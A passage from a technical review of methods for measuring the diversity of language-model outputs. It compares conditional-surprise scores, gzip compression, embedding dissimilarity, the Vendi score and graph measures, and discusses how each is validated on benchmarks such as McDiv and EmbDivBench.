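Under Qwen2.5-3B, the scrambled sets scored 0.29 and the coherent ones 0.19, the reverse of the intended order. The scrambled sets scored higher because their aₙ in the table was about 4.5 times that of the coherent sets, while their coherence was lower by a factor of only 2.8. Khoriaty and colleagues remark that Qwen's predictions reflected the templates beneath the scrambling, but that cannot explain the reversal, because a detected pattern lowers aₙ. GPT-2 predicts scrambled words less well, so its coherence factor for them was 0.10, low enough to keep the intended order. A stronger scorer can thus weaken the penalty on bad text. Khoriaty and colleagues still recommend strong scorers because they see detecting subtle patterns as the purpose of the method.

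The mixed sets had the highest score under both scorers, although they were expected to fall in the middle. This can happen because a single incoherent response can raise the score. Suppose none of ten responses helps to predict the others, and each has a rate of 0.8 bits per byte. Then aₙ is 0.8, C is 0.57 and the score is 0.46. If one response is replaced with gibberish at 7 bits per byte, the average rate rises to 1.42 and C falls to 0.37, but the score rises to 0.53. Khoriaty and colleagues chose this form of average so that a single incoherent response would drive C towards zero, but in a set of ten C falls far too little. They suggest checking the spread of the individual rates, which was 0.73 for the mixed sets under Qwen and 0.11 for the coherent sets with several modes. Raising C to a higher power would strengthen the penalty, but they have not tested that.

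The same arithmetic limits the score. For responses with nothing in common, the score is h × 2^(−h), which peaks at 0.53 when h is 1.44 bits per byte and falls to 0.39 at 2.88 bits per byte. The score can exceed 0.53 only if the other responses make each one harder to predict on average. Among sets whose responses have nothing in common, the ranking therefore depends only on how predictable the writing is.

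### From base model to assistant

The more realistic test used OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every post-training stage. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The prompts were 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of how varied models' answers are. Each version generated ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 100 tokens, and Qwen2.5-3B scored the responses over 25 orderings.

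Surprise per byte falls as a response goes on, so all 40 responses to a prompt were cut to the length of the shortest. Prompts whose shortest response was under 50 bytes were dropped, which left 150 from AlpacaEval and 39 from NoveltyBench.

| Version | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| Preference training | 0.286 | 0.312 |
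| Final, after reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

About three quarters of the score's total drop on AlpacaEval, and a little under two thirds on NoveltyBench, happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the score little. On AlpacaEval, every later version's curve was below the base model's from the second response onwards, so the result does not depend on stopping at ten responses. A word-count measure and an embedding measure also fell on the same prompts. The base model's score of 0.481 is close to the 0.53 ceiling, which may reduce its measured lead over the later versions.

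Before the test, Khoriaty and colleagues registered predictions that the score would fall from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, and from the base model to the final version. They report that all three falls were significant after correcting for multiple tests. At least one copy of their results table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the AlpacaEval drop from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, which would mean no evidence of a drop. This must be an error, because the average drop was 0.675 standard deviations of the per-prompt differences, which is about eight standard errors from zero with 150 prompts. The much smaller difference between preference training and the final version had an uncorrected p-value of 0.004, in a comparison they label exploratory.

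Length matching removed 111 of the 300 prompts, and the removals were not random. The base model's very short replies caused most of them on AlpacaEval, and the fine-tuned model's short answers caused most of them on NoveltyBench. A cut at 50 bytes also leaves only about ten English words, so for some prompts the comparison covers little more than how the responses begin. Assistants tend to open with stock phrases, which could exaggerate the decline. However, when Khoriaty and colleagues scored all 300 prompts without cutting any responses, the decline still appeared and the three predicted differences remained significant.

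This test is better evidence for the formula than the results on human-labelled response sets, where the formula does worse than the best embedding measure. The authors chose C × aₙ after comparing it with alternatives on the whole labelled benchmark, with no data held out, but they had fixed the formula before scoring OLMo. They describe the product as a pragmatic choice, not one required by theory, and recommend publishing the full curve beside it.

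The method would be harder to use on long mathematical solutions. Ten solutions of 3,200 tokens each would fill Qwen2.5-3B's context of 32,000 tokens, and the computation for each pass grows roughly with the square of the combined length. Ten responses and 50 orderings require 60 passes, including ten short ones for the coherence factor.

### Compression as a cheaper version

A file-compression program can do a rough version of the same job. The program gzip shortens a text by replacing strings that have already occurred with brief pointers to the earlier occurrence, so a repetitive set of responses shrinks more than a varied one. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applies it to all of a model's outputs joined together. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to the responses to one prompt and then averages over prompts:

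compression ratio = size of the joined responses after gzip / size before

A higher ratio here means more diversity, but in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) it means less, because that paper inverts the ratio. The paper uses gzip for its speed, since measures that compare every pair of texts can become impractical with even a few hundred texts.

The compression ratio is closely related to conditional surprise, because any language model can be used to compress a text to about as many bits as the text's NLL. The sum of the curve, in total bits, is therefore roughly the size to which the scorer could compress the whole response set. Gzip replaces the scorer with a far cruder predictor that has no model of English and exploits only exact repeats. The compression ratio also covers the whole set, including the first response, whereas aₙ uses only the end of the curve.

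Among the four solutions to 15 × 12, D copies A's wording, so after A, gzip would encode most of D as repeated text. It would compress B much less, because B rewords A. A language model can also use A's meaning to predict B. But D's wrong answer would probably add only a few bits under either method, because it changes only one digit, so neither is a good way to detect different final answers in a response set.

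A variant detects repeated grammatical patterns even when the words differ. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compresses the result.

Compression and likelihood can rank two bodies of text differently for predictability. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine-written texts compressed to 0.587 of their original size and human texts to 0.541, so the machine texts had fewer exact repeats. Yet the machine texts also had lower perplexity under GPT-2, at 30.2 against 40.0. This can happen because a text can avoid repeating itself and still use phrases that are likely under a language model. These figures describe single texts, not sets of responses.

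### Other measures based on conditional probability

*A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (2026) measures how much information one response gives about another when the query is known. A value of zero means that it gives none. If the sampler's probabilities are already known, the value is zero for any two independent draws, however repetitive the sampler is. In the method of Khoriaty and colleagues, earlier responses help predict later ones only because the scorer starts without information about which responses the sampler tends to produce.

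*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) does not need several reference answers to the same prompt. Wu and Farnia pool many prompt-output pairs and estimate the conditional entropy, which is the entropy of prompts and outputs together minus the entropy of the prompts alone. A second version computes the entropies from matrices. They found that models' outputs vary less, given the prompt, than the corresponding training data does. The training data provides a natural reference point, which a score such as 0.281 bits per byte lacks.

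Any measure that relies on a scoring model can give a different result when the scorer changes, as happened when GPT-2 and Qwen scored the scrambled sets. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025), in *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, found the same problem in real data. They measured how widely token-level surprise varied within sets of image captions written by people and by five models. When the scorer was a simple word-sequence model trained on captions, the human captions had roughly twice the variance of the models' captions. When a general language model scored the same captions, the models' captions had the higher variance.

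## Embedding dissimilarity

Embedding dissimilarity is computed from the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, without using probabilities. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 ways to compute diversity from embeddings and found that this average, which they call mean pairwise distance, is the most common.

### From text to score

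For K responses to one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the encoder over each response. It produces one vector for every token, and each vector also reflects the surrounding tokens.
2. Combine, or pool, the token vectors into a single vector for the response.
3. Divide that vector by its length, so that every response has a vector of length 1.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of responses. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs.
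5. Average the cosines and subtract the result from one.

With e₁, …, e_K for the vectors, the formula is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j

If three responses have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. Karouzos and colleagues apply the formula to 16 responses per prompt, which gives 120 pairs, and average the scores over prompts.

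Small differences in the formula change the score. Some studies pair each response with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. This multiplies the score by (K − 1)/K, so the three responses above would score 0.13, while the score for a set of 16 would fall by only 6%. Without these self-pairs, the expected score does not depend on the number of responses, so sets of different sizes can be compared. Other studies report the sum of the distances instead of the mean. The sum grows quickly with the size of the set, since 8 responses form 28 pairs and 16 form 120. Su and colleagues found the name "remote-clique" used for the sum in one paper and for the mean in another.

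### Encoders and what they learn

The score depends heavily on what the encoder learned to do. Three encoders illustrate the range:

| Encoder | Main training task | Usual pooling | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B encoder | restoring missing stretches of text | none built in | 512 tokens during training |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | matching sentences that belong together | mean of all tokens | 384 tokens by default |
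| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | finding and ranking relevant texts | last token | about 32,000 tokens |

T5 is a Google model with two parts: an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. Restoring missing text does not require similar texts to have similar vectors. The other two models went through contrastive training, which makes this an explicit goal. Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, applied such training to T5. For a text v with a related text v⁺, and a batch of other texts that each have a partner of their own, the loss is

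loss = −log [exp(cos(v, v⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(v, vⱼ⁺)/τ)], where the sum runs over all the partners in the batch

The loss is small when v lies closer to its own partner than to the others. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Ni and colleagues set it to 0.01, so a partner whose cosine with v is 0.05 higher than another's has about 148 times as much weight in the sum.

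The choice of pairs determines which differences the encoder learns to separate. In one stage of training, Ni and colleagues used 275,000 examples, each containing a sentence, a partner that follows logically from it, and a sentence that contradicts it, which the encoder learns to push away. Such training separates contradictory sentences even when they share most of their words. Training an encoder to find documents on the right topic does less to separate "the answer is 180" from "the answer is 170". Su and colleagues base their main conclusions on MiniLM, a small encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They consider Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger relative of the model in the table, less suitable because its developers optimised it for retrieval and ranking. When they switched to an encoder of writing style, the scores no longer captured differences in meaning.

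Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so Karouzos and colleagues also use UniXcoder, an encoder trained on code, and a measure that compares the programs' syntax trees.

Even an encoder trained to represent meaning can miss a change in the final answers. Karouzos and colleagues had a reasoning model solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without first writing out its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but embedding dissimilarity under all-mpnet-base-v2 stayed at 0.05. They also scored the answers with a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if all the answers imply one another and 1 if they are neutral on average. It rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which they attribute to a greater variety of wrong answers.

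In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) have a language model label each story in eight respects, including genre, location and the main character's name, and compute the entropy of the labels. The choice of which differences to measure is therefore not left to an encoder. A high score for location means that the stories are set in varied places, which is easier to interpret than a distance between vectors, though the labels depend on the model that assigns them.

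### Pooling, and a token that T5 does not have

Suppose a response has three tokens with vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Mean pooling gives (1, 1), first-token pooling gives (2, 0) and last-token pooling gives (1, 2). The best rule depends on how the encoder works. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, the first vector reflects only the first token, while the last can reflect the whole text, which is why Qwen3-Embedding uses last-token pooling. In BERT, an older Google encoder, and in T5's encoder, every vector can reflect the whole text.

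BERT also places a classification token (CLS) before every text. The token doesn't represent a word, and one of BERT's original training tasks used its vector, so researchers often treat that vector as a summary of the text.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied the answers of several separately trained agents are by computing embedding dissimilarity from the T5-3B encoder's vectors for the classification token.

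Ni and colleagues point out that T5 has no classification token and that no part of its training uses the first token's vector in particular. Subramaniam and colleagues do not specify which vector they used instead of a classification token's. The most likely candidate is the vector in the first position, where BERT has its classification token. In T5 that vector belongs to the first word, or piece of a word, in the answer.

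Ni and colleagues tested how well such vectors work. They used seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and computed the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. The averages for the base-sized models were:

| Vector | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BERT, classification token | 0.29 |
| BERT, mean of all tokens | 0.55 |
| T5 encoder, first token | 0.10 |
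| T5 encoder, mean of all tokens | 0.56 |
| T5 encoder, mean, after contrastive training on sentence pairs | 0.82 |

On one of the seven collections, the correlation for T5's first token was −0.21, so pairs that people considered more similar tended to have lower cosines. The first token's vector still contains information about the text. Simple classifiers that Ni and colleagues trained on it for seven other tasks averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 89% for the mean. Unlike cosine similarity, a classifier can learn which entries of the vector matter.

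A larger model does not solve the problem. For the T5-3B encoder, mean pooling without further training had a correlation of 0.51, slightly below the smaller model's 0.56. Contrastive training raised it to 0.84. Ni and colleagues did not report first-token pooling at this size. Their tests used short texts, so the figures may not apply exactly to long mathematical solutions.

If Subramaniam and colleagues used the first vector, their scores probably depend a good deal on how the answers begin. A model that comes to open every solution with "To solve this problem" could lose dissimilarity even if its methods stay varied. Separately trained agents could keep a high score by settling on different openings. The scores may still reflect a real change in the answers, but they can't distinguish a change in reasoning from a change in opening words. A simple check would be to score the same answers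 again with mean pooling and a contrastively trained encoder, such as the 3B version of Sentence-T5.

### Which text to compare

An encoder's length limit can cut off most of a solution. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 drops everything after the 384th token, which is 88% of a 3,200-token solution. Two solutions that set up a problem in the same way and then use different methods may therefore have nearly identical embeddings. The limit also cuts off the final answer, which usually comes last. Solutions that differ only in their openings may appear more different than they are.

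Su and colleagues list several ways to handle longer texts, including averaging the vectors of separate passages and using an encoder that accepts long inputs. Both can still miss small but important differences. If an average covers a thousand tokens, a wrong digit in one token has little effect unless it also changes the vectors of many other tokens.

Reasoning models write a long trace of working before their final answer. Karouzos and colleagues delete this trace before computing any score, and they note that their results concern the diversity of final answers, not of reasoning paths. If a model uses algebra in one trace and trial and error in another but presents the same solution both times, the scores do not reflect the difference. Deleting traces also affects comparisons with base models, which have no separate trace, so any working they write stays in the text that the encoder processes.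 Keeping the traces would not by itself fix this, since a short length limit would leave only the beginning of each one.

Another choice is whether to drop wrong answers before measuring dissimilarity. Karouzos and colleagues report it both for all 16 answers and for the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the base model's score falls from 0.411 to 0.123 when only correct programs count. The score of the finished Instruct model, an assistant that answers without a reasoning trace, barely changes, from 0.093 to 0.091. The base model is more than four times as diverse as the assistant when all answers count, but only about a third more diverse when wrong ones are dropped.

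Dropping wrong answers can also change which problems contribute, because a problem needs at least two correct answers to form a pair. The base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score of 0.123 probably comes from 23 problems or fewer, which may be unusually easy.

Subramaniam and colleagues apply a different filter. Their agents answer a question, receive a summary of one another's answers, and then respond again. The score covers only the final responses that match the majority answer. This excludes disagreement about the final answer from the score, but it doesn't ensure correctness, because the majority can be wrong. With three agents, full agreement leaves three pairs to compare, a two-to-one split leaves one pair, and three different answers leave none.

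### Why unrelated texts can have similar vectors

For many encoders, even unrelated texts have high cosines rather than cosines near 0, because the vectors point in a narrow range of directions. This property is called anisotropy.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that every vector has two parts, one that is the same for all texts and one that is specific to the text and at right angles to the shared part. If the shared part accounts for a fraction s of each vector's squared length, then

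cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) = s + (1 − s) × cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where u is the text-specific part. With s = 0.8, two texts whose specific parts have nothing in common still have a cosine of 0.8. A set of such texts has a dissimilarity of only 0.2, the same as the three responses in the first example. Under an encoder with s = 0, a score of 0.2 would instead mean that the responses are close to one another.

More generally, the dissimilarity in this model is (1 − s) times the dissimilarity of the text-specific parts. If those parts have an average cosine of 0.5, the same responses score 0.10 under an encoder with s = 0.8 and 0.45 under one with s = 0.1. Raw values from T5-3B, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B are therefore not on the same scale, and "dissimilarity was 0.2" has little meaning without the name of the encoder and the pooling rule.

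Dissimilarity scores are easier to interpret against a baseline. A researcher can score answers to unrelated prompts with the same encoder and length limit, then report how far the response sets fall below that score. If unrelated answers score 0.25, a response set at 0.2 is highly varied. The baseline corrects for the encoder's scale, but not for errors in how the encoder ranks pairs of answers by dissimilarity.

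The T5 results include both problems. Ni and colleagues link the weak correlations of untrained T5 vectors to anisotropy, and note that T5's original training does nothing to prevent it. But in the simple model above, a larger shared part raises every cosine without changing their order, and a rank correlation depends only on order. A correlation of 0.10 therefore means the cosines were largely in the wrong order, and rescaling the final score could not fix that.

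### What the average leaves out

Very different response sets can have the same average cosine. If a set of four contains two distinct responses, each appearing twice, and the cosine between them is 0, then two of the six pairwise cosines are 1 and four are 0. The average is 1/3, so the dissimilarity is 0.67. A set of four distinct responses also has a dissimilarity of 0.67 if every pairwise cosine is 1/3.

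This happens because the score depends only on the average of the response vectors. If m is that average, then

D = [K / (K − 1)] × (1 − ‖m‖²)

In both sets ‖m‖² is 1/2, so the score is 4/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. Sets of the same size get the same score if their average vectors have the same length, however the individual vectors are arranged around the average.

The Vendi score uses the whole table of similarities instead. Put the cosines in a K × K matrix G, with ones on the diagonal because each response is identical to itself, and divide every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in the entropy formula:

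Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is the share of the response embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of K perpendicular directions. The score is 1 if all the responses are identical, because one direction then has the entire share, and K if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other, because each direction then has a share of 1/K.

For the two identical pairs, the matrix consists of two separate blocks:

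G =
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1

Each block has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so G has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing these by 4 gives 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the Vendi score is 2, the number of distinct responses.

For the four evenly separated responses, G has ones on the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere else. Multiplying it by a vector of four ones gives 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 times the same vector, so one eigenvalue is 2. In any direction whose entries add up to zero, the eigenvalue is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and there are three such perpendicular directions. Dividing by 4 gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and so

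entropy = ½ log 2 + 3 × (1/6) log 6 = ½ log 12

Vendi score = √12 ≈ 3.46

The score is below 4 because the responses are still partly similar.

The same contrast appears in real data. For the base model, Karouzos and colleagues report a dissimilarity of 0.411 on HumanEval and 0.408 on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of values. The Vendi scores from the same embeddings are 2.5 on HumanEval and 4.6 on PRISM. With a dissimilarity of 0.41, 16 evenly separated responses would have a Vendi score of about 5.5, while two groups of eight identical responses would have a score of about 1.9. The HumanEval programs therefore seem to fall into a few groups, and the PRISM answers seem to be more evenly spread. The dissimilarities and Vendi scores are averages over many prompts, so this pattern may not hold for every prompt.

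The Vendi score uses the same cosines as the average, so it has the same limits on what it can detect. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Anisotropy also makes the Vendi score misleading as an effective number of responses. Four unrelated texts whose cosines are all 0.8 have a Vendi score of only 1.8. The score also depends on the size of the set. If every cosine is 1/3, the score rises from 3.46 with 4 responses to about 10.5 with 16, while the average dissimilarity stays at 0.67.

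### Formulas based on neighbours and graphs

Other formulas summarise the distances differently. Su and colleagues, who tested them on data with known structure, advise against the simple average. If the distance between two responses is one minus their cosine, the two sets of four compare as follows:

| Formula | Two identical pairs | Four evenly separated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dissimilarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
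| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.67 |
| Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion | 1 | 2 |
| Diameter | 1 | 0.67 |

Chamfer distance is the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour. It detects near-duplicates well but ignores how far apart groups of responses are. For example, two pairs of identical responses score 0 even if the pairs have nothing in common, because every response has an exact copy.

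Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion is the smallest total length of links that connects all the responses, where the length of a link is the distance between the two responses it joins. Four responses need three links. For the identical pairs, two links have length 0 and the link between the pairs has length 1, for a total of 1. For the evenly separated responses, each link has length 2/3, for a total of 2. Adding an exact copy of an existing response leaves the total unchanged, while a response unlike all the others adds a long link. Because the measure is a total, it usually grows with the number of responses.

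Diameter is the largest distance between any two responses. It ranks the two sets in the opposite order, and a single odd response can determine its value.

Graph Entropy also links the responses in a graph, then computes an entropy from the graph's structure. Several formulas with this name differ in how they weight the links and which quantities they use as shares. In a simple version, each response's share is the total distance to its neighbours divided by the sum of those totals for all responses. Every response in both sets of four has a total distance of 2, so every share is 1/4. Both sets therefore have an entropy of log 4, and this version cannot distinguish them. A study that reports Graph Entropy therefore needs to state the exact formula.

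## Tests of whether the measures track diversity

To check a diversity measure, a researcher needs response sets whose diversity is known by some other means. Researchers have used four kinds of check:

- Construction. The researcher builds sets that differ in a known way, such as five separate ideas and five wordings of one idea. If the score moves in the right direction, the measure detects that kind of difference. The result doesn't extend to other kinds, and it misleads if the sets also differ in some way the researcher did not intend.
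- Ratings. People or a language model score how varied each set is. Ratings come closest to what readers mean by diversity, but raters often disagree, and bad writing can influence them.
- Temperature. The sampling temperature itself serves as the label, and sets generated at higher temperatures count as more diverse. Such sets cost almost nothing to produce, but a measure can follow temperature just by reacting to odd wording.
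- Agreement. If two measures rank the same sets in a similar order, a conclusion based on one probably holds under the other. Both can still be wrong, especially if they use the same embeddings.

### McDiv: five ideas against one idea reworded

Tevet and Berant built a benchmark called McDiv. A crowd worker receives a short context (a prompt to complete, a dialogue to reply to or a story to finish) and writes five different continuations, which form the high-diversity set. The same worker then picks one of them and paraphrases it five times. These paraphrases, which vary in wording but not content, form the low-diversity set.

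The usual score on McDiv is optimal classification accuracy, which is the share of sets that fall on the correct side of the single cut-off on a measure that best separates the two kinds of set. Guessing gives about 0.5.

Khoriaty and colleagues computed their conditional-surprise score for 6,002 McDiv sets, using Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer, and compared the results with those Tevet and Berant had obtained for older measures.

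| Measure | Prompt completion | Dialogue replies | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dissimilarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Conditional surprise × coherence (C × aₙ) | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| Conditional surprise alone (aₙ) | 0.781 | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| Distinct-n | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Coherence factor alone (C) | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.594 |

Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, performs best on all three tasks. Conditional surprise beats distinct-n, a simple count of word sequences, only on prompt completion.

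Distinct-n does fairly well here because people who write five different continuations also use more different words. Tevet and Berant selected a subset of about 3,000 sets, McDiv_nuggets, so that distinct-n would have no correlation with the label. On prompt completion within this subset, distinct-n falls to 0.514, while embedding dissimilarity still reaches 0.850 and C × aₙ reaches 0.785. Both measures therefore detect something about content that a count of words does not.

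The row for C also tests ordinary held-out NLL. C depends only on the average NLL per byte and falls as that rises, so it ranks the sets in exactly the reverse order. Reversing the sign of C's rank correlation with the label therefore gives the correlation for NLL, which is −0.14 on prompt completion, 0.01 on dialogue replies and −0.17 on story endings. The average NLL of five continuations is thus almost no help in telling whether they contain five ideas or one, and on two of the three tasks it tends to be slightly lower, rather than higher, for the sets with five ideas.

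The design should produce a result near zero. If a worker chose the idea to paraphrase at random and reworded it naturally, the low-diversity set would on average have the same NLL as the high-diversity set, because NLL is computed one response at a time. A researcher who sees only the NLL therefore cannot tell a set of five different ideas from a set of five paraphrases. The result does not show whether NLL and diversity rise together as a model trains.

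### The flaw in the low-diversity sets

The paraphrased sets differ from the others in more than diversity. On the story endings in McDiv_nuggets, Khoriaty and colleagues found that the first response averaged 1.154 bits per byte in a low-diversity set and 0.977 in a high-diversity set. Diversity cannot explain this gap, because the scorer has seen no other response when it scores the first. The low-diversity responses are a little shorter, at 46.5 bytes against 52.7, and shorter texts tend to have higher rates. But among responses of similar length, the gap stays between 0.14 and 0.18 bits per byte up to 80 bytes and disappears only in the longest group.

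Khoriaty and colleagues think that workers tended to choose specific or dramatic endings to paraphrase. In one low-diversity set, a basketball game is tied and the ending is "He scored winner". A typical high-diversity ending, in which a restaurant owner fires a careless cook, is easier to predict. Strained rewording is another possible cause, because someone who has to express one idea in five more ways soon runs out of natural phrases. "He scored winner", for example, is ungrammatical. Comparing each chosen ending with its paraphrases, and with the four endings the worker did not choose, would distinguish between the two explanations.

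The flaw distorts measures based on probability. The extra surprise raises aₙ for the low-diversity sets, where it should be low, but helps C by lowering the coherence of those sets. Part of the advantage of C × aₙ over aₙ alone is therefore an artefact, and Khoriaty and colleagues expect aₙ to carry most of the signal on data without the flaw. The flaw also makes ordinary NLL look worse, whose true correlation is probably closer to zero than −0.17. Embedding dissimilarity doesn't use surprise, so the flaw affects it less.

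Khoriaty and colleagues tried a stronger scorer, replacing Qwen2.5-3B with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, but results got slightly worse on 11 of 12 classification tasks and the gap with Sentence-BERT remained. They call the comparison preliminary because they had not rerun it after fixing a bug in their code. So far, it does not support their advice to use stronger scorers.

### Temperature as the label

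Tevet and Berant also released DecTest, in which a model generates each response set at a known temperature. The results on it differ sharply from those on McDiv. The table gives rank correlations on prompt completion, with the values for ordinary NLL again derived from C.

| Measure | Correlation with McDiv label | Correlation with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dissimilarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
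| C × aₙ | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| aₙ | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Distinct-n | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary NLL per byte | −0.14 | 0.73 |

Ordinary NLL looks about as good as embedding dissimilarity when tested against temperature, but it fails when tested on whether the responses contain different ideas. High-temperature text contains more unlikely tokens, and an outside scorer also tends to give these low probabilities, so NLL rises even if the ideas stay the same. A rise in NLL with temperature therefore shows that NLL detects randomness, but not that it detects different ideas. Khoriaty and colleagues treat the result for aₙ as a sanity check for the same reason, since temperature directly scales the entropy that aₙ responds to.

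### Variety, balance and disparity tested separately

McDiv contrasts two extremes, so it cannot show which aspect of diversity a measure responds to. Su and colleagues designed EmbDivBench to test variety, balance and disparity one at a time. They compared 21 measures computed from embeddings, on sequences of five datasets in which only one of the three properties changes:

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50 in steps of 10.
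- For balance, 50 categories range from evenly filled to strongly skewed.
- For disparity, 50 categories belong to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups. With 10 groups, many of the categories are close relatives.

Every dataset has 10,000 items. In the simulated version, the items are random vectors scattered around category centres, which are scattered around group centres. In the text version, they are sentences from English Wikipedia, with an article's topic as the category and its wider domain as the group. The encoder is MiniLM, and every sequence is repeated with five random seeds. The result is the rank correlation between a measure's scores and the true order of the five datasets. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

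On simulated data, six measures, including embedding dissimilarity, had average correlations of at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between seeds. No measure did so on Wikipedia sentences, where the average correlation for embedding dissimilarity fell to about half its simulated value. Graph Entropy had the highest average on the sentences, at 0.88. Cluster Inertia, which groups the embeddings and adds up the squared distances to each group's centre, averaged 0.85, Chamfer distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Disparity was the hardest property to detect in both the simulated data and the sentences.

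Based on these results, Su and colleagues advise against using embedding dissimilarity. They recommend Chamfer distance or minimum-spanning-tree dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and minimum-spanning-tree dispersion for disparity. For a single general measure, they suggest Graph Entropy, with the Vendi score as the second choice.

The average may do badly because adding categories to an already varied set changes few pairs, and the result may not carry over to small response sets. Two randomly chosen items share a category 2.5% of the time with 40 equally common categories and 2% of the time with 50. The increase therefore changes only one pair in 200, and in the variety sequence even those pairs stay within the same broader group. Chance differences between the selected topics can easily hide such a small change in the average. By contrast, suppose 16 solutions to a problem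 all use one method, and after some intervention eight of them use another. Then 64 of the 120 pairs, or 53%, combine different methods, and the average should respond strongly if the encoder separates the methods.

The advice is therefore better supported for large collections of text than for 16 answers to one question. But even for small sets, the average does not reflect how the responses cluster, so a second formula is still useful alongside it.

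Su and colleagues report other limits. They tested only single English sentences, and say it is unclear whether the results apply to paragraphs or documents. They checked the order of the scores but not the size of the differences. The text labels are also noisy. One author examined 750 sentences and found that about 18% were not really about their topic. The noise was similar at all five levels, so it should weaken the correlations without favouring a particular order.

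The results also depended on the encoder. Embedding dissimilarity was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, but reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5-Mistral-7B, which is similar in size to the Qwen encoder, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. A good result therefore applies to the combination of formula and encoder tested. The accuracy of 0.897 on McDiv is evidence for embedding dissimilarity with Sentence-BERT, but not with the T5-3B encoder, which had no contrastive training.

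### Ratings by people and by models

Constructed sets have clear labels, but only for the differences built into them, whereas ratings can cover any difference a reader notices. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) used ratings to compare 12 measures on sets of four sentences. The sentences had to combine everyday words such as "dog", "park" and "walk".

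The rater was OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second in 87% of pairs, even though the order was random. Zhang and colleagues instead had it rate each set separately from 1 to 5, averaged five ratings per set, and dropped pairs whose averages were less than 0.5 apart. Five people with linguistic training then judged 70 pairs, and on average they agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of them. The five people agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

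Embedding dissimilarity matched GPT-4o's preference in 72% to 80% of pairs, depending on which model had written the sentences. Self-BLEU, based on shared word sequences, matched it in 48% to 53%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Most of that gap came from bad text. The test included sets of grammatical nonsense and sets with shuffled words, always paired with other damaged sets. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, the figures were:

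| Measure | Good sentences | Damaged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Embedding dissimilarity | 72.3% | 80.7% |

The two measures did about equally well on good sentences and on a second dataset, in which models explained why an absurd statement made no sense. Humans checked only good sentences, so the ranking of the measures on damaged ones depends on GPT-4o alone, which was told not to count nonsense as diversity. The study is strong evidence that word overlap fails on broken text, but weaker evidence that embeddings are better for fluent answers.

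Broken text also raised embedding dissimilarity. The average, in hundredths, was 42.0 for nonsense, compared with 26.8 for ordinary sets and 17.5 for sets in which three of the four sentences expressed the same idea. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate diversity without also considering quality.

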